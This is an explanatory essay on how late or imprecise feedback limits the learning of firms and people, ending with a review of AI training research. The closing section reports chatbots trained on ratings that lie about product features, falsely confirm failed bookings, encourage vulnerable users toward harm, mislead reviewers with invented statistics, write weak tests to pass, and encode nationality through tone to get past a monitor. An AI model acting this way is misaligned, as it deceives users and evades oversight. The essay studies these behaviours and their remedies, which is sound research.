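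In an average year of the survey, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms went out of business, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. If those rates held for seven years and every firm stayed in its fifth, about 51% of the least productive firms and 74% of the most productive would survive. Selection clearly favors productive firms, but it is slow and error-prone. Of the firms that closed, 36% came from the bottom fifth and 13% from the top. Profitability had no significant effect on survival once the researchers allowed for other factors.

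One reason for the mistakes is that owners decide when to close, and they differ in how much poor performance they will tolerate. Earlier research found that owners with more education and experience were less likely to tolerate poor results, presumably because they could earn more elsewhere, while others kept weak businesses going because they enjoyed the work. Whether a firm closes therefore depends partly on its performance and partly on the owner's other options.

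Productivity accounted for 11% of the variance in growth in high-tech industries, compared with 20% in other industries. The gap is uncertain because there were only 152 high-tech firms, but it is consistent with late feedback, since a firm developing a new product may look unproductive for years.

### Reasons to think selection is stronger

All these figures measure productivity in money, which is their most serious problem. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker a day and sells them for $2.00 each, while another makes 100 and sells them for $2.50. The second looks more productive because it takes in $250 per worker and the first only $240, but the first is more efficient, and its lower price may be winning customers. If the first bakery is growing as a result, a study that uses revenue would wrongly show the less productive firm growing.

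In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson published a study of industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Firms that were more efficient in physical terms tended to charge lower prices, as Bottazzi and colleagues acknowledge in a caveat to their own results. Foster and her co-authors argued that markets select firms for profitability, which depends on demand as well as efficiency. Earlier studies had mixed demand and efficiency together, and so understated how much each affects survival.

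This is a good reason to think that the true effect of efficiency is larger than the measured one, but it doesn't explain why measured profitability predicts growth even less well than productivity does. Part of the answer may be that these studies measure profit as a percentage of sales, which is also a poor proxy because a firm can grow quickly by accepting a lower percentage.

Another possibility is that the researchers compared firms that don't compete. Dosi and colleagues point out that Fiat, Audi and Ferrari are all classed as car manufacturers, but few buyers choose between a Fiat 500 and a Ferrari. Selection could be strong within each smaller market and still be hard to see in the industry as a whole. This would also explain why changes matter more than levels, since an improvement helps a firm against its real competitors wherever it started. The conjecture is reasonable, but Bottazzi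 and colleagues used narrower industries and still found a weak relationship.

Selection may be unusually slow in manufacturing. The data in the four-country study didn't distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing data, so its estimates leave out selection by entry and exit. Research reviewed in Dosi and colleagues' study of new firms found that resources moved between American shops at rates about 50% higher than between factories, and that openings and closures contributed much more to productivity growth in retailing than in manufacturing. Shop owners have usually sunk less money into their businesses than factory owners have, so shops open and close more readily.

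Together, these objections suggest that the 14–19% figure understates the effect of real efficiency on growth, perhaps by a lot. They make it harder to say how strong selection is, but they give little support to the idea that competition forces every firm close to the best it could do.

### Bagels delivered and bagels priced

Another way to study the limits of firms is to work out the most profitable decision and compare it with what a firm did. This is rarely possible, because outsiders seldom know enough about a firm's costs and customers. *Bagels and donuts for sale* (Levitt, 2016) studies an unusually simple business, a bagel and doughnut delivery company owned by an economist trained at MIT. It analyses twelve years of data on more than 80,000 deliveries.

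The owner was extremely good at deciding how many bagels to deliver, but he set his prices too low. The two decisions gave him very different feedback. Suppose a bagel costs 25 cents, sells for $1 and is worthless the next day. Adding one more to a delivery pays off if the chance of selling it is above 25%, so the best delivery sells out about one day in four. The owner can check this by counting the leftovers after every delivery.

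The bagel seller can't tell from leftovers whether $1.10 would be a better price. He has to charge it for a while and then separate its effect from those of holidays, the weather and changes in his customers' staff. However many bagels he sells, he learns little about the price if he rarely changes it.

This is only one business, and the decisions differ in other ways too. For example, an owner may avoid raising prices because he dislikes annoying people. But the same person ran both sides of the business for years, so a lack of intelligence or training can't explain why he did so much better at one than the other.

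### Supermarkets that charge the same price everywhere

Large companies with professional managers also forgo profit. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) studied the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores from 64 chains. Each chain charged nearly the same prices in all its stores, although their customers differed greatly in income. A $10,000 difference in customers' average income went with prices only about 0.5% higher between stores in the same chain, but about 4% higher between chains.

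To estimate what this policy loses, DellaVigna and Gentzkow used the price elasticity of demand, written η, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If sales are proportional to P^η and each unit costs c, profit is proportional to (P − c) × P^η. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the most profitable price:

best price = c × η ÷ (1 + η)

In a typical chain, the price elasticity of demand, η, was about −2.8 at stores with price-sensitive customers and −2.2 at stores with less sensitive ones. The most profitable price is about 1.55 times cost at the first kind of store and 1.82 times cost at the second, a difference of 17%. Actual prices differed by 0.4%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain lost $16.1 million in profit a year, or 1.6% of revenue. That is a large loss, since operating profit in the business is only about 3% of revenue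 by the estimate they use.

Weekly sales might be misleading here, since shoppers who stock up during a promotion look more sensitive to price than they are. DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked this using 114 stores that changed hands in mergers. The stores' prices jumped from the old chain's level to the new chain's, although their customers stayed much the same. Customers responded less to these lasting changes than to weekly ones, with an average elasticity of −1.4 instead of −2.0. But at stores where customers were more sensitive from week to week, they were generally also more sensitive in the long run. The differences between stores therefore appear to be real, although the exact loss is uncertain.

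### Inertia or noise

DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that the main cause of uniform pricing is managerial inertia. A consultant they interviewed said that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, chains chose to work on the timing of promotions rather than on price differences between stores. A manager who proposes varying prices also has to persuade colleagues whose budgets and targets assume uniform ones, and she may get most of the blame for a failed experiment but will share the benefit of a successful one. The chains that stood to gain most in total varied their prices somewhat more than others, which is consistent with inertia if changing the system requires a large fixed effort.

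Retailers often cite their reputation as a reason for uniform pricing. The British supermarket Asda told regulators that abandoning its national pricing would be "commercial suicide". DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that this is the main reason in America, because few shoppers in Ohio know what the same chain charges in Wisconsin, and companies such as Starbucks and McDonald's vary their prices without much protest.

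Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, offer an explanation that faults managers less. They used an even larger dataset, covering close to 50,000 products in 17,184 stores. They estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that stores of the same chain in the same area had similar customers, and that the chain's own data usually weren't precise enough to tell the stores apart. Suppose a chain estimates elasticities of −2.2 and −2.8 for two stores, each with a standard error of 0.5. The gap of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance. A manager who set different prices on that basis would often be responding to noise.

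The two explanations apply to somewhat different decisions. Hitsch and colleagues' explanation is most convincing for neighbouring stores and single brands. A chain could adjust all the prices in a store by one factor based on local income, which requires much less information, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow think even this crude scheme would bring large gains. But they also calculated that setting one ideal price per state would improve little on what chains already do. Most of the gain must therefore come from differences between stores within a state, where the demand estimates have to be more precise. The $16.1 million figure also depends on the chain knowing each store's elasticities, so a real chain working from noisy estimates would gain less.

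Noise and inertia can also reinforce each other, because a moderately wrong price reduces profit only slightly. By the formula above, a store with an elasticity of −2.2 that charges 8% less than its best price loses only about 1% of its gross profit, which nobody would notice in one store's accounts. The loss is large only when added up over hundreds of stores, and a chain that charges the same price in all of them can't compare stores with different prices. Competition doesn't correct the mistake either, as long as the other chains are making it too.

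### An experiment on management

A firm's profit may fall short of an economist's estimate of its best possible profit for several reasons. The managers may lack information or ignore information they have, or the estimate may leave out a cost that the managers know about. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change one of the factors and observe the result.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2013, with a small group of large textile firms in India. They gave some factories free advice from management consultants on practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines and keeping track of stock. Productivity in those factories rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control group, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more factories.

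This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing firms because the factories that got help were chosen at random. It shows that these firms could have done much better, and that competition had neither forced them to improve nor driven them out. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't improved mainly because their owners lacked information. Some owners hadn't heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. The researchers also thought that well-run firms had been slow to displace badly run ones because the owners of well-run firms had limited time to manage more factories.

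Several of the practices gave managers more detailed feedback. A daily record of defects, for example, may let them trace a problem to a particular loom. But the consultants supplied the records along with advice on how to act on them, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback alone. The data on growth and pricing can't isolate the effect of feedback either, because those studies didn't vary how soon or how precisely firms learned their results.

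## Experiments with people and simulated organisations when results come late

Researchers can change the delay in an experiment or simulation while keeping the rest of the problem the same, which they can't do in a study of company records. Experiments and simulations have found that late results can slow learning, cause swings, and favour choices that bring early rewards. A learner who knows about the delay can largely avoid the swings, but the bias towards early rewards is harder to avoid.

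### Correcting an error seen too late

Suppose an oven is 20 degrees too cool and its display shows the temperature from one minute ago. Each minute, the cook corrects the whole error on the display. She first raises the temperature by 20 degrees, which is exactly right, but a minute later the display still shows the old error. She adds another 20, and now the oven is 20 degrees too hot. If she keeps doing this, the oven will swing between too hot and too cool forever. If she corrects only half the displayed error each time, the swings die out within a few minutes.

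More generally, suppose a controller corrects a fraction k of the error it saw d steps ago:

next error = current error − k × (error d steps ago)

The swings die out only if k is below this limit:

largest stable k = 2 sin(π ÷ (2(2d + 1)))

At the limit, the error oscillates in a wave without growing or shrinking. If the wave advances by an angle θ each step, the error changes between steps by up to 2 sin(θ/2) times the wave's height, so k must equal 2 sin(θ/2). This change is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the wave. The d + ½ steps from the old reading to the middle of the change it causes must therefore span a quarter of a cycle, so (d + ½)θ = π/2 and θ = π/(2d + 1).

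The limit on the fraction of the error corrected per step is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay, and about 0.15 with a ten-step delay. With a ten-step delay, a controller that corrects a fifth of the error per step exceeds this limit, so its swings keep growing. To avoid overshooting at all, it would have to correct no more than about 3.5% per step.

The cook can do much better if she remembers her own adjustments. She can add 20 degrees, note that the display doesn't show the change yet, and wait. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares people who forget the adjustments they have already made to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes until the first one arrives.

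### Orders already on the way

Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, tested whether people make this mistake in the "beer game". Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders from the next, and deliveries take several weeks. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, then eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not discuss it.

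Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players, including students and senior executives. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Stocks ran out and then piled up, in cycles of about 21 weeks. The swings grew along the supply chain. When customers raised their orders by four cases, the brewery's orders rose by 28 on average before falling.

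Sterman fitted each player's orders to a rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way)

Here α is the fraction of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the fraction of outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1. A player who counts all outstanding orders can safely correct the whole shortfall every week. On average, players behaved as if β were 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders.

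One brewery player had a β of zero, which meant ignoring beer already on order, and an α of 0.65. This player ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived, and later had 69 cases in stock. Another brewery player received orders from the distributor that swung even more widely, but counted the beer on the way and passed on slightly smaller swings.

Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, the majority drew a large rise and fall. They thought better forecasts would have helped, but even a perfect forecast doesn't stop a player from reordering beer that they have already ordered and not yet received.

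The swings persisted when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told all the players how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational reasons for swings. Giving players this information reduced the uncertainty about demand that could have made the earlier task unusually hard.

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment that also removed the other players. Each of 49 people, including economists and company presidents, managed a simulated economy's production of machinery, with every current figure on the screen and no time limit. Demand from outside the industry rose once, from 450 to 500 units. The score was the average gap between capacity and demand. The best possible score was 19, and the players averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case.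 Only four restored balance before the game ended. For 27 of the 49, Sterman found no statistically significant sign that they took outstanding orders into account.

But forgetting those orders only partly explains the result. The industry needs machinery to make machinery, so each order also raised demand. When Sterman simulated the players' average ordering rule without that link, capacity settled quickly and didn't swing. The players' rule was reasonable for a firm too small to affect its market, but it failed here because they didn't allow for their own effect on demand.

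People learn to cope with some delays. Sterman's example is alcohol, which inexperienced drinkers often misjudge because they have another drink before feeling the last one. Most improve, because the effects are hard to miss and come by the next morning. A manager whose investments take years to finish gets far fewer chances to learn, and may leave the job before seeing the first result.

### Misjudging the delay

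The cook and the beer players know roughly what their actions do, but a manager often has to find out which activities work at all. If she misjudges how long results take to appear, she can draw the wrong conclusion about what works.

In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a manager who divides resources among three activities, such as production, maintenance and improving the production process. The best division gives half to the most valuable activity, a third to the next and a sixth to the last. Output changes smoothly with the division and has a single peak, so the problem is easy.

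They tried four ways of learning. One repeats divisions between activities that have gone well. Another makes random changes and keeps those that help. A third compares changes in each activity with changes in output. The fourth starts with the formula for output and estimates the numbers in it from all past results. With no delay, the four methods averaged between 94% and nearly 100% of the best possible output after 240 periods. Picking a division at random and never changing it would average 74.5%.

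The researchers then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still assumed the effect was immediate. As the delay grew, output under all four methods fell below 74.5%, so learning from experience had become worse than not learning. In 3,000 further runs with varied settings, each additional period by which the manager misjudged the delay lowered final output by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the method. The method that knew the formula lost the most per period but still had the highest average output.

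Suppose a factory manager expects process improvement to pay off in three months, but it takes a year. She moves workers from production to improvement, and output falls. Three months later it is still down, so she concludes that improvement doesn't work. She moves the workers back, output rises at once, and her conclusion looks right. Eventually the neglected machines begin to fail, and she settles on a division of workers between production and improvement where any change seems to make things worse. In many of the simulations, the manager stopped experimenting at a division like this. She could not tell from the results that a much better one existed, or that the delay she had assumed was wrong.

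The published version, *Effects of feedback delay on learning* (2009), reports that all four methods reliably find the best division if the delay is short or if the manager estimates it correctly. If she misjudges it, they are much slower and often never find the best division. Even a manager who knows that results take three months can only work out how she should have changed her plan three months ago, and she may have changed it several times since.

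### Giving up before the payoff

In that model, each activity contributes to output in every period. In other tasks, a series of steps earns nothing until the last one. In *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, Rahmandad (2008) simulated organisations that choose one of three actions each period. With a delay of K periods, the best strategy is to take an unrewarded action K times and then a different one, which earns 1.

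The organisation keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action after each possible recent history. A delay of K periods requires 3^(K+1) estimates, which is 9 for a delay of one period and 2,187 for a delay of six. The time organisations took to settle on a strategy grew almost as fast, multiplying by about 2.6 with each additional period of delay.

Many of the simulated organisations settled on a poor strategy, because the early steps of a good one look worthless at first. For example, suppose only the last step of a four-step strategy brings a reward, and an organisation starts by valuing every step at zero. The first time it happens to complete all four steps, it learns that the fourth is valuable. The next time, it learns that the third is valuable because it leads to the fourth. It has to complete the sequence four times before the first step looks worth taking, and by then it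 has usually switched to something that brought a reward sooner.

The simulated organisations did much better when they experimented more. The table shows the share that found the best strategy, first with learning settings tuned to perform well at each delay, and then with a rule that made them try known actions equally often for the first 60% of the run.

| Delay (periods) | Tuned settings | Forced experimentation |
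|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 88.6% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 84.1% |

The runs with forced experimentation were also longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. At a delay of six, they lasted 24,000 periods, or 2,000 years for a firm making one decision a month.

Learning takes this long partly because the organisation treats every history as a separate case. A person who understood why the early steps were necessary wouldn't need to try thousands of sequences. But beliefs about how things work can also hinder learning. When Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through a run with a delay of four, fewer than 1% of organisations ended up with the best strategy. Making them experiment as much as new organisations didn't help, because they soon went back to relying on their old estimates.

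### Quick returns in a simulated service firm

Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, tested people on a problem of this kind in two experiments. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an earlier account of the first experiment, describes a simulated service business in which players set pay and decide how complex the work should be. A "low road" of low pay and simple jobs produces fairly good profits quickly. A "high road" of better pay and more skilled work loses money at first but is 50% more profitable in the long run.

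The researchers recruited 859 people online. About a third passed a test of attention and understanding, and 249 finished the experiment attentively. The researchers randomly assigned them to short or long delays, and to results with or without noise. Everyone played four practice rounds of 24 simulated quarters, then chose a final strategy, with a reward for long-run performance.

Long delays moved people towards the low road of lower pay and simpler work. In the regressions, the coefficient for a long delay was −514 for pay, −0.185 for work complexity and −3,448 for profit, all in the simulation's own units and all more than twice their standard errors. The profit coefficient probably overstates the loss, because the regression includes an interaction between delay and noise, and the standard errors suggest that the researchers coded the two noise conditions as 1 and 2, not 0 and 1. If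 so, a long delay reduced profit by about 2,100 without noise and about 700 with it.

Noise reduced profit by about 1,600 when delays were short, but by only about 230 when they were long. Perhaps people who had already given up on the high road had little profit left to lose. The experiment is good evidence that delay biases people towards quick returns, but delay, noise and personal characteristics together accounted for only 7% of the variation in profit, so this bias explains only a small part of how well any one person did.

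Rahmandad and Gary also studied experienced managers, who moved towards quick returns as well. Delay and uncertainty also made people hold on to the strategy they had believed in at the start. Managers were more confident in those beliefs than other participants, and they did worse when the simulated business didn't work the way they expected. For example, an experienced restaurateur who is sure that training never pays will find plenty of support for that view in the first six months, before the benefits of training appear.

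Delay made Rahmandad's simulated organisations more varied, because each got stuck in a different routine, but *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* found that it made people more alike, since most settled on the low road. The simulated organisations had many mediocre routines to fall into, whereas the service business offered one obvious quick return and people started with similar beliefs. When delay makes firms more alike, competition has less variation to select from.

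### Which effects a learner can avoid

Swings are the easiest to prevent. Someone can respond fully without overshooting if they know the delay, keep track of corrections already made, and know how large the effects of those corrections will be. The effects are easy to predict with beer orders, since ten cases ordered are ten cases delivered, but harder to predict with a training programme.

Learners can avoid only part of the slowdown that delayed results cause. A learner that knows the delay can match each result to the right decision. It still has to guess until the first results arrive, but bandit theory suggests that the remaining loss can be small in a stable environment. *ManyClasses 1*, an experiment in 38 college classes, found no general difference in learning between students given immediate feedback and those given delayed feedback (estimated effect 0.002, 95% interval −0.05 to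 0.05). Feedback on coursework normally identifies the answer it refers to, so students can still use it when it comes late.

Knowing the length of the delay does the least to prevent the bias towards early payoffs. Most of the organisations in Rahmandad's simulation abandoned the best strategy even though they tracked exactly as many past actions as mattered, and so in effect knew how long the delay was. Forced experimentation worked because it made them continue through steps that seemed worthless. A firm can do the same only if its owners and lenders are willing to pay for those steps.

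### What laboratory tasks leave out

Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse than they are. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and players compete for a few dollars. Real managers have more time, better records and advisers. Sterman doesn't believe that managers forget their own orders. He suggests that the problem arises in markets where nobody knows what all the competitors together have on order, as when several developers respond to the same shortage of offices. American production figures from 1947 to 1987 show swings that grow from retail sales to raw materials, much as in the game, but can't show that the same mistake caused those swings.

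Other features make the tasks easier than real life. The payoffs usually stay fixed, and a simulated organisation can lose money for thousands of periods without closing. Real firms have to stay in business until the results arrive, and their customers and competitors may change in the meantime.

The tasks also reward players for the outcome they are meant to pursue, such as the lowest total cost or the best long-run performance. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may choose the low road even if she knows how long training takes to show results. Teaching her about delays wouldn't change her choice, because the problem, if there is one, is the bonus scheme.

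## Training experiments on what early or imperfect feedback rewards

A badly timed score can affect an AI model in training much as a badly timed bonus affects a manager. The effect is easier to study in models because researchers can train copies of the same model on the same task and change only the score. When the score was based on first impressions, the models often learned to make a better impression while their results stayed the same or got worse.

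### Rating a purchase before trying it

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise the customers of a simulated online shop, and varied when the customers gave their ratings. Each customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three products, but only the chatbot can see their specifications. The customer asks the chatbot some questions, then buys one product or nothing.

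The researchers measured how well this turned out for the customer, which they called true utility:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The score is −1 for buying a third television that lacks 8K resolution, however cheap it is.

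The shops' chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared pairs of conversations with chatbots from different shops and chose the service it preferred, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version of the experiment, it chose before finding out whether its purchase was suitable, and in the other, it chose after a simulation had revealed this.

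The table shows results for the smaller chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are common training methods. PPO uses a scoring model, as in the usual form of RLHF, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

| Method | When customers gave ratings | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
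| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores less than zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their needs. The chatbots had learned to claim that products had features that the specifications ruled out or didn't mention. PPO, which optimises the score more actively, did more damage than DPO, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

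With ratings given after the simulated outcome, utility rose along with satisfaction instead of falling. It reached only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, so the shop assistant was still not very good. The larger chatbot showed the same pattern when Liang's team trained it to recommend restaurants and online courses.

### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

A customer who rates a chatbot's advice before acting on it has to predict the outcome, partly from the advice itself. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic. It can't do this if a simulation determines the outcome without access to the conversation, because its claims about a product then can't affect the outcome.

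Random errors in the simulation slow the chatbot's learning, as with Rad and colleagues' faulty checker. But honest advice still earns better ratings as long as the simulation predicts good outcomes more often for suitable purchases than for unsuitable ones. Liang and colleagues tested this by using the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the large model, but PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12.

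A simulation with consistent errors could do more harm. The chatbot can't change the simulated outcome of a given purchase, but it influences what customers buy. If the simulation always overrated a certain brand, training would favour recommending that brand.

The simulation also has to run long enough to include the consequences that matter. Liang's team proved that when a judge sees N steps of the future, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most:

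γ^(N+1) × (highest benefit per step − lowest benefit per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If benefits range from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.9, a chatbot could achieve at most 10 points in total. The estimate can be wrong by up to 9 points when N is 0, 3.1 points when N is 10, and 0.05 points when N is 50. A one-month simulation would miss most of what the restaurant owner wants to know, because her regulars leave after three years.

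### Real customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and was 3.71 for the other. The first chatbot's customers had a true utility of −0.16 and a regret rate of 64%, compared with 0.43 and 23% for the second.

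An ordinary satisfaction survey would have shown a developer almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with how well they had done. So training had made the chatbot worse and the usual check on it uninformative.

Nobody in this study spent their own money, and the researchers assigned each person a requirement. The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate, since the simulation only had to reveal whether a product had a listed feature. No comparable list shows whether a business plan will work. The simulated judge's preference matched that of most people in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, which suggests it was realistic, but ten is a small sample. The experiment is good evidence that early ratings can reward false claims when customers can't check them, but it can't show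 how often this happens in released systems.

### Convincing the judge

Concern about this grew out of two experiments published in 2024. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program.

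Training made people more likely to approve the models' work but hardly changed how often it was correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work as correct.

| Task and source of the training score | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
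| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. One invented statistics to support its answer, and a reviewer cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running a few simple tests. One of these programs passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of a thorough set. A model without this training wrote a program for the same problem that passed 58.3% of that set, yet its reviewer could easily find the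 error.

In a pilot study for the programming task, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this shortcut by rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests available. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the score caused the problem rather than RL itself. They didn't test whether reviewers with more time or expertise would also have been misled.

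The other experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might not find out until she reached the airport, long after giving her rating.

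In another task, users described temptations such as drug use, and some gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer could easily miss harm this rare, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have about a 36% chance of including none of these users.

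Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data. For bookings, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also did little, even when they made up 75% of it.

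The researchers designed these simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. But it does show that the average user's good judgement doesn't protect a minority from a model that can tell users apart. In 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that agreed with users excessively. Much of the research that followed looked for better feedback or tested what competition rewards.

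### Competing for an audience

In a market, the judge is often a customer choosing between rivals. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. El and Zou gave a model a real product description, candidate biography or news article and had it write two messages. An audience of 20 simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of both messages.

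The trained models won more often, but usually not by much. In sales, the 8-billion-parameter Llama won about 56% of contests against the same model before training, while a Qwen model of similar size won barely more than half. The table shows how often a separate AI judge found harmful content before training and after the second version of training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
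|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both versions of training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

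The 188.6% rise in disinformation that the paper reports comes from Qwen, whose rate on the social media task rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama also won more often on that task, but it made false claims less often. The headline figures for sales and elections combine gains and harms from different models or training methods, so they don't describe a single tradeoff.

Part of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from selection by the audience, because Qwen's misrepresentations increased even though its sales pitches hardly became more successful. Comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help test this.

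Training the model to predict the audience's thoughts gives it much more detailed feedback than a single vote, and it raised win rates slightly more on average. But it didn't reduce harm on average, because the extra detail came from the same audience, which couldn't check the facts. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

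### Whether bad habits spread

A model that learns to mislead customers might remain honest elsewhere, or it might become less honest in general. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting consistently appeared in closely related ones, and often in quite different ones. But standard tests for flattery and toxic language frequently showed little or no change. Adding safety examples sometimes improved the test scores without making the model's advice much safer.

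Liang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on shopping conversations, then gave it unrelated tests. After training on immediate ratings, its accuracy at recognising invented answers fell from 57% to 50%, and the share of requests for private information it refused fell from 62% to 58%. Training the original model on hindsight ratings instead raised accuracy to 58% and refusals to 71%.

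These changes are mostly small, and some other scores hardly moved. But they suggest that a flawed score can affect more than the task it measures, and that better feedback on one task can have wider benefits.

### Paying for a forecast

Hindsight helps if someone can see or simulate the outcome and judge it correctly. If the outcome is a poor measure, giving it more influence can make matters worse. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent multi-step reward hacks by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

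In ordinary RL, an action at step i gets credit for the reward at that step and for everything that follows. If r is the reward at each step and later rewards count for less by a factor γ, the total is:

ordinary credit = rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

MONA credit = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

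The model can still learn to plan ahead, because the overseer approves of actions that look likely to help later. But it gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful, even if the trick would eventually earn a high reward.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for how thorough the tests were. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass. Training with MONA used the same scores but didn't reward the model's choice of tests when its program later passed them. The MONA-trained model scored lower, but its programs did better on a separate, thorough set of tests.

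In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it got about the best score possible without using nationality.

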